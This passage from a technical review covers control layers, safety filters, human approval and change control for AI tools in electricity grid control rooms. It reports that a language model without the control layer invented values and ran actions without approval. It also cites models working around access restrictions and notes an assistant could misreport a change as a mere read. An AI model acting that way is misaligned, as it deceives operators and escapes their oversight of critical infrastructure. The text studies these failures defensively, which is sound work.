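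The rule checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a complete answer took about two seconds for a single user. These checks cover permissions and formatting, and an N-1 check with AC power flow would take additional time.

The researchers also ran the main model without the layer, three times through the task set:

| Measure | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needing approval that ran without it | 0 of 45 runs | 45 of 45 runs |
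| Answers with every number backed by results | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Runs over the step limit | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
| Right tool chosen | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% |

The result in the first row is not very surprising, because the approval step was part of the layer the researchers removed, so nothing remained to stop an action. The second row is more informative about the model, which chose the right tool almost as often as before but frequently gave numbers that the results did not support. In 30 runs with missing data, it invented values.

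In another comparison, a simple rule-based program replaced the language model. The layer still guaranteed that the rules held, but the program was less flexible and chose the right tool only 77.4% of the time.

### Permission and provenance are not good advice

The four rules guarantee that the assistant had permission for what it did and that its numbers have a known origin, but not that it answered the right question. In 11 of the 310 runs that tested tool choice, the model picked the wrong source or settings and returned genuine data the user hadn't asked for. For example, it gave the generation forecast when the user had asked for demand, or solar output instead of wind.

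The layer prints the source and time beside each value, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to use a simulated control room to test whether operators notice it.

A number whose origin is fully recorded can still describe the grid poorly. The digital twin divides the measured national demand equally among its 20 loads. Real demand is much more concentrated around cities, so the calculated flow on a line could be far from the true flow. This error is acceptable when testing whether the rules hold, but not when deciding whether to open a line.

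The assistant also does not propose switching actions on the real grid. The three tools that need approval are a simulation of line outages and two functions that start forecasts. To use a similar assistant for switching, a TSO would need to add a check on grid limits.

The 1,416 runs also provide less evidence than 1,416 independent tests would. Mylonas and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the rules hold in at least about 99.8% of runs, and say that this applies to their fixed set of tasks. The set contains only 87 distinct requests, and each model received them three times with randomness in its answers switched off. If each distinct request counted once, the 3/n rule would give a lower bound of about 96.6%, and even that treats similar requests as independent. For a program with fixed rules, testing new kinds of request and reviewing the code are more useful than repeating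 the same tasks.

### Filters that correct an action

Some AI controllers must act every few seconds or faster, and rejecting their output could leave equipment without a command. A safety filter changes the command instead, by as little as possible, so that the grid stays within a defined safe region. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) discusses filters based on control barrier functions, which measure how much margin is left. In a simple form, the filter solves this problem at each moment:

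minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_AI is the command from the AI controller, u is the corrected command, h is the remaining margin and α sets how fast the margin may shrink. If a line with a 500 MW limit carries 480 MW, h is 20 MW. With α at 0.1 per second, the flow may rise by at most 2 MW per second, falling to 1 MW per second when the flow reaches 490 MW. The flow can approach the limit but never cross it, if the model is right and the equipment can deliver the correction.

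*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* suggests that such a filter could keep line flows within limits by supervising the system that automatically adjusts generators. It also lists open problems: a battery may be too empty to provide the correction, and filters on different devices may interact and make the grid unstable.

Putting a filter into practice can weaken its guarantee. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, start with an ideal filter that keeps grid frequency within limits after a sudden imbalance. This filter is impractical because it would need a central computer and a full model. They replace it with local filters in the inverters that connect equipment such as batteries and solar parks to the grid. Each local filter uses only its own estimates of frequency and its rate of change. They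 then calculate how far the grid could depart from its ideal behaviour and by how much frequency might exceed its limits. This is weaker than guaranteeing that frequency stays within limits, but engineers can use the figure to set a safety margin.

Switching is harder to correct gradually, because a line is either open or closed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a filter that simulates each proposed action and accepts it if no line exceeds its maximum loading, usually 100%. Otherwise, the filter searches a small set of prepared actions for the safe one closest to the proposal. In the four-line example, this filter would accept the dangerous proposal, because it tests only the loading right after the action, which is 467 MW, or 93% of the limit. Its definition of safe also needs to include the N-1 cases.

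Replacing a proposal can also be unfair or wasteful. The gate in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) protects a small simulated distribution grid. If the proposed power exchanges would break a limit, the gate scales them all down by the same factor, searching for the smallest cut that works. This keeps the grid within its limits but also cuts exchanges that did not contribute to the problem. Other methods make more targeted corrections. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) adjust the commands to devices that move power between distribution lines, and report results close to those of a full AC optimisation.

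When an AI tool advises people, rejecting a bad proposal is usually better than silently replacing it. Operators should know that the proposal was bad, and silent corrections would hide a decline in the tool's performance. A controller that needs a substitute action when its own is rejected should at least record every correction.

### ARIA's gatekeeper and its grid projects

An N-1 check covers one proposal and a list of possible losses. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, aimed to guarantee much more. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the programme's original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety, and includes balancing electricity grids as an example.

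The gatekeeper starts with a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a definition of harm, both of which people must review. AI then helps to produce a controller and a proof about its behaviour. The proof may be very hard to find, but a simple and trustworthy program can check it. The guarantee has this form:

for every starting condition in a stated set, P(harm) ≤ p

Dalrymple also included two safeguards for operation. If the system can't verify one of the main controller's actions, it switches to a more cautious backup with stronger guarantees. A monitor compares incoming data with the model and raises an alarm when they diverge.

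In its call for proposals for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a further £8.4 million about a year later. One project, University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, is about coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its researchers say that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators and other companies from adopting AI methods for this task. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within grid limits, and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise grid frequency. Both are useful steps, but neither is a working gatekeeper for a transmission control room.

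ARIA then moved the £18 million for developing specialised AI models to its mathematical tools. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said general models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to develop specialised ones made less sense. ARIA later also dropped the second call for applications in physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, though first-phase projects could finish and a few might receive extensions. It is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

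Grid control remains a possibility for later. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, lists energy dispatch and transmission planning among many potential uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Gatekeepers have yet to be demonstrated on grids, but the cancelled call is not evidence that they can't work there, because ARIA gave the pace of AI progress as its reason for the change.

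### Can a guarantee survive a wrong grid model?

The case for formal guarantees is strongest for rare events, because a proof covers even combinations that have never occurred and that no tester thought to try. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple argues that "probably safe" is too low a standard for energy grids. To construct a proof, engineers must also write down their assumptions, which others can then challenge.

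The main objection is that a proof can be valid for a model that doesn't match the real grid. Ammann describes guarantees as "relative to a formal model" and acknowledges that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions. She also doubts that it would always be practical to find a complete proof of stability for a neural network controlling a power grid. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how demanding the modelling would be. A model that omitted generators disconnecting because of high voltage could have supported a valid proof that the grid was safe.

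A simple bound shows how much the model matters. Let p be the proven limit on the probability of harm when the model is right, and q the probability that the model is wrong. Then:

P(harm) ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in a thousand, the bound is about one in a thousand. Reducing p a hundredfold with a stronger proof would barely change the bound, while halving q by reducing errors in the grid model would almost halve it. TSOs don't know q precisely, but they can estimate part of it by recording how often predicted and measured flows disagree.

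The N-1 checks that control rooms already use share this weakness, since they also depend on the grid model, and they cover far fewer conditions than formal methods do. Adding a proof to existing protection does no harm in itself, but it becomes dangerous when a TSO uses the proof to justify removing something else, such as a safety margin or an operator's review. ARIA hopes that guarantees will allow AI into areas that now require constant human oversight, where an error in the grid model would matter most.

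A sensible compromise is to treat the guarantee as valid only while measurements agree with the model. When they diverge, the gate should stop passing proposals and hand over to a fallback that depends less on the model. Protection relays are a good last line of defence because many of them act on local measurements and fixed settings, without using the central grid model. However, a monitor that compares measurements with the model can detect only differences that appear in the measurements, and in a fast collapse it may detect them too late.

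## Human approval and override

An automatic gate checks an AI tool's proposal against the grid model, but an operator may know something the model leaves out, for example that a repair crew has just asked for another hour on a line. This is one reason to require an operator's approval before a proposal is carried out. How much safety this adds depends on how long the operator has to decide, what they can see and what happens if they refuse.

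### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each action before it happens, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* calls human-in-the-loop, or supervise a tool that acts by itself, which it calls human-on-the-loop. The paper also describes fully automatic operation within limits people set in advance, and a human-in-command mode in which people set the goals, the limits and the point at which a decision must come back to them.

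The tasks below partly follow that paper, and the times are rough estimates.

| Form | Time the operator needs | Grid tasks it can suit | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Minutes to hours before the action | Switching plans, redispatch, restoring supply after a failure | Approval becomes a habit |
| Supervising | A minute or more to notice a problem, understand it and step in | Slow voltage adjustments on a stable grid, planning of maintenance | Attention drifts during long quiet periods |
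| Setting limits in advance | Days or weeks beforehand, none during the event | Fast voltage control, emergency load shedding | The limits may not suit an unforeseen event |

Approval and supervision differ most when the operator is busy with something else, because a tool that needs approval takes no action until the operator responds, while a tool that is only supervised goes ahead.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, from the AI4REALNET project, distinguishes ways of dividing work between people and AI. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the tool gathers information and may suggest actions, but people carry them out. GridOptions works this way. Under "full AI-based control", the tool performs simple functions that operators combine to complete a task, and operators must be able to take back detailed control if something fails.

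Joint decision-making lies between these, with the operator and the tool each able to observe, decide and act. The framework requires two-way communication here about who is doing what. For example, suppose the four parallel lines from the earlier example carry 1,000 MW in total, and the operator and the tool each decide to open a different line. Either action alone passes the N-1 check, because losing one of the three remaining lines would leave two carrying 500 MW each. If both go ahead, only two lines remain, and the loss of one would put 1,000 MW on a line with a 500 MW limit.

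### The last time to decide

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a "Last Time To Decide" for every grid action. It is the deadline minus the time the action takes to have an effect. The tool and its checks use up part of what is left:

time for the operator = deadline − time to carry out the action − time for the tool and its checks

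Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes, and the switching that would relieve it takes eight minutes, including calls to the substation. The operator must decide within 12 minutes of the alarm. If the tool takes five minutes and the AC check takes one, the operator has six minutes to read the proposal, compare it with an alternative and give the order.

Earlier decisions allow more time but rest on poorer forecasts. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, drew on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. They propose a different division of labour for each timescale:

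- **Day ahead:** the operator compares several forecasts and looks for plans that would work under more than one, without committing to any.
- **During the day:** the operator and the tool build a set of plans in stages, to adopt as conditions become clearer.
- **Real time:** the operator restricts the search to one region and less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan.

Control rooms have not yet tested these designs. The designs imply that an approval given the evening before should lapse if the forecast changes by more than a stated amount, because the operator approved the plan for different grid conditions.

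### What approval requires

A confirmation button can create an illusion of control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) warns that this happens when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. According to the paper, overseers need relevant information that they can notice and interpret, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances.

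In a control room, authority means an operator can refuse a proposal without proving it wrong or finding a manager. Incentives can undermine that authority. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, and a TSO that judged its operators by how much redispatch they avoided could have the same problem.

Operators also need information that doesn't come from the tool, because the tool and the gate may rely on the same faulty measurement. Calling the substation or reading a separate meter is slower but provides independent evidence. Training should cover what the tool leaves out, because an operator who doesn't know that ToOp ignores short-circuit currents has no reason to check them.

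An operator can realistically refuse an AI tool's proposal only if another plan is available. If the tool offers a single proposal two minutes before the deadline and no other plan is ready, the operator can only accept it or let the line disconnect. A TSO could require a conventional plan to be ready before the tool's proposal arrives, even if that plan costs more.

Someone in the control room must be able to switch the tool off. Closing an advisory dashboard is simple, but a controller that sends commands needs a defined state to return to, such as its last safe settings or conventional control. Operators also need to see which commands are still in progress. Mussi and colleagues also call for clear notifications and a way back to manual control.

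One operator can't do all the oversight, because someone who rejects a bad plan may still not notice that the tool has been getting worse for a month. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or engineers study results over time and can retrain or redesign the tool.

### The GridOptions user test

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it at TenneT. Each session took place in the control room with one operator.

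In the first wave, all eight operators answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 sub-tasks. The researchers recorded each sub-task as a failure, a success with help or a success without help. Nobody failed a sub-task, and four operators completed all 11 without help. Two others asked a question only in the last tasks, which involved substation drawings, and the remaining two needed help more often.

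The second wave included three of the eight participants. The researchers chose two because they had done very well in the first wave, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who had done less well. The three carried out a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded how they used the tool, then rated its usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
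|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected way of working | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The results are good evidence that senior operators can navigate the tool. Testing the entire user group is also a strength, but that group has only eight people, and the usability score depends on three of them, two of whom were chosen for their skill. The lowest-rated aspect of usability was how well the tool was integrated, at 3–4 out of 5.

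The test provides much less evidence about oversight. Viebahn and colleagues state that it included no poor AI suggestions, so it could not show whether operators would notice one. It also included no high-workload situations, and the researchers expect that stress might change the results. Because operators made few mistakes, the test provided little evidence about how they would recover from one.

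The trust score of 69.2, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate, should also be read with caution because the operators had little familiarity with AI. A higher score would not necessarily be safer, since trust should match the tool's reliability.

Operators followed the expected 20-step workflow, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open a drawing of the substation and see the exact switching actions. They skipped these steps because they already knew the actions. This saves time when the plan is familiar and correct, but an operator who skips the drawing could miss an unexpected change to a familiar plan.

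### Several options instead of one recommendation

GridOptions shows operators several plans partly because the aims conflict. The plan with the lowest loading may need the most switching, and the operator is better placed to judge which matters more that day. Another reason is that a single recommendation invites a yes or no, and people may fix on it without considering alternatives. The tool follows an approach called Evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to them. Viebahn and colleagues say this reduces both over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance, where they reject good advice.

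Two experiments have tested the idea, though with lay people and not in control rooms. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and relied less on wrong predictions, but it also rejected correct ones slightly more often.

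Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found that showing people evidence only when they clicked a button, which represented Evaluative AI, did not significantly improve their decisions. Participants in five groups used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group worked without help, and the others received a recommendation, evidence, both, or evidence on request. With evidence on request, participants looked at it only superficially.

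Le's participants saw some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's had to ask for it. This difference may matter for GridOptions, which shows an overview first and puts the detailed line loadings behind further clicks. It would be sensible to show each plan's worst N-1 loading on the overview.

Neither experiment settles the matter for grid operators. They are professionals who can recalculate the power flow results they are shown, whereas the participants saw how strongly each feature of a house or person had influenced a statistical model. However the plans are displayed, an operator who compares them carefully can still choose a bad one if they all rest on the same wrong forecast. It is plausible that offering several options reduces over-reliance, but the GridOptions test could not confirm this because it contained no bad advice to reject.

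### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

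| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image themselves, but this independent information did not protect them from wrong AI suggestions. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI product was simulated.

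Other research suggests that professionals usually show less automation bias than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the participants who showed it were online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and three other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of it.

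The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a control room, rejecting an AI's plan should therefore take no more clicks, forms or phone calls than accepting it.

The evidence from grid control rooms is limited and points to the opposite problem. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a neural network that recommends responses to contingencies. The test took place in a realistic simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The only participant, a power system engineer with experience of real-time operation, solved each scenario once with the tool and once without it,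 in trials of about ten minutes.

The one operator tested was slightly faster without the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant, and he often disregarded its advice. In five of the six scenarios he trusted it less than the written procedures on every measure, partly because it identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and because its proposals often departed from normal practice. His heart rate also suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with the tool. A test of one person can't establish how operators generally behave, but it shows how a tool can add work without changing any decisions.

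Results from other control rooms are more encouraging. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report that, among 47 people in a simulated chemical plant, those with AI advice perceived a lower workload and were more aware of the situation than those without it. They also cite a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system cut errors and decision time by 25% each and raised accuracy by 18%. These figures show that good advice helps, but not how often people would catch bad advice.

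Operators may also be less likely to accept good advice when it looks unusual. In the collision-avoidance experiment from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, a move that went against the usual rule. Grid operators might similarly resist an unfamiliar substation layout, even when it is the safer choice.

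### Testing whether oversight works

A better test would include planted errors, as two medical studies did. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* put clinicians in a realistic simulation and gave them some unsafe treatment recommendations, to measure whether the clinicians rejected these or asked a senior colleague for help. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, mixed six wrong recommendations with 18 correct ones. The errors were made to be plausible, and participants were not told how many there were.

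When testing human review of a switching tool's plans, the useful errors to plant are those the runtime gate would miss. For example, a plan might switch equipment where a crew is working, exceed a short-circuit limit the gate doesn't check, or rely on an outdated forecast. Planting a plan that breaks a thermal limit makes little sense if the gate would block it anyway.

A test of whether operators catch errors planted in an AI's plans should count both the bad plans they accept and the good ones they reject. Otherwise, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If eight operators each faced six bad plans and caught all 48, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would still be about 6%, by the 3/n rule. The true uncertainty would be greater, because six decisions by one person are not independent. Operators may also be less alert in real use, where errors should be much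 rarer than the one in four used in the test.

Half the test cases could run under time pressure, with other alarms sounding. In the experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more targets. An automated aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3% with the aid and 88.3% without it.

In the last part of the test, researchers should take the tool away midway through an evening of grid congestion and measure how long operators need to reach a safe plan with their ordinary software. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET already has protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience on a platform called InteractiveAI. TSOs could add these exercises to those protocols.

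### Must a person approve every control action?

Some argue that AI should never change the grid without a person's approval. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff from RTE and TenneT, consider a human in the loop essential to prevent critical failures and want final decisions to stay under human supervision. People can recognise a situation the training data didn't contain, weigh consequences nobody programmed and be held accountable for the result. Mussi and colleagues describe how an operator who trusts an AI tool too much in an emergency might fail to intervene manually and let failures cascade. They also acknowledge that how far human oversight is feasible is still an open question.

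The argument against requiring human approval is that some events happen too fast for it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* accepts fully automatic operation where people are too slow, if the design includes tested safeguards, and reserves approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring supply. An approval step would have been useless in the last seconds of the 2025 blackout, when Spain's operators had no time to connect the remaining reactors by hand. Requiring approval could also do harm by delaying an action that would have worked.

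Protection relays already work by advance approval. What is new is a tool whose response engineers can't read from a list of settings. They can still approve the limits around it. An invented rule for a voltage controller might read:

- Connect a reactor only if voltage at the substation has stayed above 420 kV for five seconds.
- Connect no more than two reactors in ten minutes.
- If measurements are missing, or voltage keeps rising after the second connection, stop and hand over to a conventional controller.

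A simple automatic device could follow the same rule without AI. The AI tool is worth having only if it makes better choices within the limits, such as which reactor to connect, and the TSO should have to show that it does.

Advance approval has a serious weakness because the people who set the limits can't foresee every event. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* points out that AI tools perform poorly when a crisis goes beyond their modelled assumptions, but also that stress and information overload impair human judgement. Handing control to a surprised operator with ten seconds left is therefore a poor fallback. It is safer for the tool to hand over to fixed automatic protection first, then to people once the grid is stable enough for them to understand it.

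In most cases, the time available should determine how people approve an AI system's actions. If operators have enough time before the decision deadline to understand a proposal and choose an alternative, a person should approve it. If they have only seconds, the limits and the fallback need approval beforehand. The hard cases allow perhaps one to five minutes, which is long enough to approve a proposal but often too short to check it. In these cases, a TSO could prepare and approve a small set of actions in advance and let the operator choose among them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but does not prohibit fully automated operation.

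### Keeping the skill to refuse

Override works only while operators can still run the grid without the tool. If a tool solves most congestion for five years, new operators may never learn to find a switching plan themselves, and experienced ones may get slower. The AI4REALNET framework lists both de-skilling and over-reliance as risks. Koster writes that TenneT's control room programme aims to strengthen operators' abilities over time, not replace their expertise. Neither the GridOptions sessions nor the PNNL trial lasted long enough to measure whether operators' skills decline.

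*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* notes that expert operators have little time to mentor newcomers, and suggests that an AI assistant could let trainees explore how the grid behaves without first mastering every simulator. This is useful for building knowledge, but trainees who always use the assistant would get no practice at working without it, which they would need to do if it failed.

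The AI4REALNET framework suggests several additions to GridOptions that would keep operators thinking. Operators could enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, be alerted when the tool recommends an action they haven't seen before, or answer a question about whether a proposal fits what they know. Entering a plan first may also reduce over-reliance on the tool. Le and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice after making a provisional decision, although studies of radiologists found that this order made experts less likely to use good advice.

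Simulator training can show both whether operators reach the right answer and whether they still understand the grid. PNNL has trained operators from four utilities, with a trainer pausing at intervals to ask questions that tested their situational awareness. PNNL offers credit towards operator certification to encourage utilities to take part, and its current work includes training in AI literacy.

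A TSO could have each operator plan a few congested days a year on a simulator without the AI tool, and compare the results with earlier years. If unaided plans became slower or less safe, the TSO would need to increase practice or rely less on the tool, because its operators would be less able to plan without it.

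## Security, change control and monitoring after release

A TSO approves an AI tool based on tests of one model with one set of data feeds and one range of grid conditions. All of these change after release, as the vendor retrains the model, engineers add data feeds and new lines open. An attacker may also make unauthorised changes.

### What an approval covers

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI agent. Each piece of test evidence is tied to a stated scope, version, workload and set of dependencies, and an earlier approval counts only while those conditions hold. The paper's example is a fictional bank and nobody has yet evaluated the method in practice, but tying approval to these conditions suits a control room well.

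Approval for a tool that recommends switching actions might cover model version 2.3, its settings and data feeds, one region of the grid, read-only access, and total demand between 8 and 18 GW. The tool may still be right above 18 GW, but nobody has shown that it is, so the operator should use the fallback.

The configuration matters as much as the model. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can serve as a read-only assistant or as an agent with authority to change operational records. Testing it as an assistant provides very little evidence about how it will behave as an agent.

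### Limiting what the tool can reach

An AI tool is safest on its own network, separate from the one that carries commands to equipment. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid as evidence that intruders can cause physical damage through computer systems. A one-way link can copy measurements to the tool and let nothing back. Operators then have to enter approved actions in the EMS by hand, which takes a minute or two but leaves an intruder in the AI tool with no direct route to a circuit breaker.

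If the tool needs a two-way connection, its account should have read-only access by default, with write access only for named actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had mostly worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can reach as well as what its instructions allow.

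Some control-system suppliers want a firmer limit. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that the International Society of Automation published with a group of them, rules out generative AI for autonomous control where the consequences could be serious, and requires a human "command broker" to make the final decision. Its reason is that generative models can respond differently to the same input. That is a fair objection, although a deterministic model can also be wrong, and will repeat the error whenever it receives the same input.

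Data and model files need protection too, because someone who alters the training data or the model's weights can influence every later answer without touching the EMS. The TSO can calculate a fingerprint of the approved model file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and check the file against it each time the tool starts. The TSO should keep the acceptance cases where neither the vendor nor the developers can edit them.

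Supplier checks depend heavily on contracts. The briefing notes that regulators' rules typically bind grid companies and not their equipment suppliers. The law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) adds that companies remain responsible for proving compliance even when a vendor does the work. During an audit they may need the vendor's documents overnight, so the contract should guarantee access to them. For an AI tool, a TSO would also want a fixed model version, notice before any change, the right to stay on the old version for a while, and the name of any other company's model inside the product.

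Logs should link each proposal to its inputs, the model version, the gate's result, the operator's decision and the command that followed. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened, and an attempted action from a completed one. The EMS should therefore keep the record of commands, because an assistant could report that it only read a setting when it had changed it.

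### Updates, rollback and the return to conventional operation

A cautious TSO installs an update in a test environment, runs it in shadow mode alongside the approved version, and then releases it to one region or one shift. If the update causes problems, staff roll back to the previous version, so they have to keep the old model together with its software, settings and data format, because an old model may not run on a new data feed. Rollback can't reverse switching that operators have already carried out.

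Sometimes the previous version is unsuitable too, for instance when the grid has changed. The TSO must then return to conventional software or manual planning, and it should practise doing so on an ordinary shift. If the tool does security analysis, its fallback must start well within the 30-minute limit that EU rules set for losing such software, and only a drill can show convincingly whether it does.

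### NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards

In North America, NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards make many of these controls mandatory. They apply to computer systems that NERC defines as tied to the reliable operation of the grid, with stricter duties for those rated medium or high impact. The central test is whether the loss or misuse of a device would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool inside the EMS would probably meet this test, but one that plans the next day's switching might not, even though a bad plan could do as much damage.

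The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted 11 revised ones in March 2026 (FERC (2026), in Order No. 919). They take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), though companies may adopt them earlier. Four matter most for AI tools:

| Subject | In force now | From April 2028 | Bearing on an AI tool |
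|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 | Controls the tool's connections and the vendor's remote access |
| Configuration changes | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Covers software updates |
| Sensitive information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4.1 | Protects grid data, including copies used for training |
| Supplier risk | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 | Covers purchases and vendors |

CIP-003-9 has applied to smaller, low-impact systems since 1 April 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). It adds controls on vendors' remote access.

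The supplier rules may change again. FERC (2025) found gaps in how the standards handle supply-chain risk and gave NERC 18 months to close them, so the new text is due in the first half of 2027.

### Where retraining slips through

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains that CIP-010-4 requires companies to keep a baseline, which records the operating systems, other software, open network ports and security patches on each system. A retrained model would count as a change if the company had listed the model as software.

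NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires companies to authorise a change only if it alters the behaviour of a cybersecurity control, such as a password rule or a firewall setting. Each company defines which changes meet that test. The standard gives software updates as an example of a change that may meet it, and a vendor's full release would probably need authorisation, but a new file of model weights inside unchanged software might well not.

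Even a change that qualifies gets only a security test. For high-impact systems, the company must try the change in a test environment, or carefully in live operation, and confirm that the security controls still work. It must also verify the source and integrity of new software before installation, where the supplier provides a way to do so. These checks help protect against tampered updates, but an authentic new model that recommends dangerous switching would pass them.

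The revised standards also make an exception for systems that cannot perform a required action. NERC gives a "black box" device as an example. The company must document the limitation and find an equally effective alternative. FERC worried that companies could grant themselves this exception without oversight, so it ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception and require companies to report its use. The exception could matter for sealed AI products that can't produce the required logs.

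### Models in the cloud and silent changes

Cloud-hosted models fit the CIP standards worst. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, explains that the standards protect identifiable devices behind a network perimeter, whereas a cloud service may run on different machines from one hour to the next. Folkerth is on the team drafting new rules but speaks for himself. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* calls most cloud use impossible for medium- and high-impact systems, because providers can't supply evidence for the more than 100 requirements that apply.

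The drafting team has proposed a parallel "100 series" of standards. A company could keep its existing systems under the present rules but would have to use the new ones for any system with a cloud component. It would write a security plan for each system, showing how it meets stated objectives. Rules on model updates would fit more naturally in such a plan than in a list of devices, though the drafters or the companies would have to choose to include them. As of August 2026, regulators had approved none of the series, and drafts of four standards were out for informal comment, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026).

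The US Department of Energy published guidance on cloud cybersecurity on 1 December 2026, which is voluntary and is not a route to CIP compliance. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes the guidance as a 244-page document that includes 56 lists of controls for cloud providers, which a TSO could give to a vendor during procurement. The evaluation step ends with a formal decision to proceed or stop, and the guidance allows that the right decision may be to change nothing.

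A cloud vendor can also replace a model overnight, and the TSO has no file to fingerprint. It can instead send the service a fixed set of test cases every night and compare the answers with stored ones. If a new model changes a share a of all answers, the chance that n cases reveal it is:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

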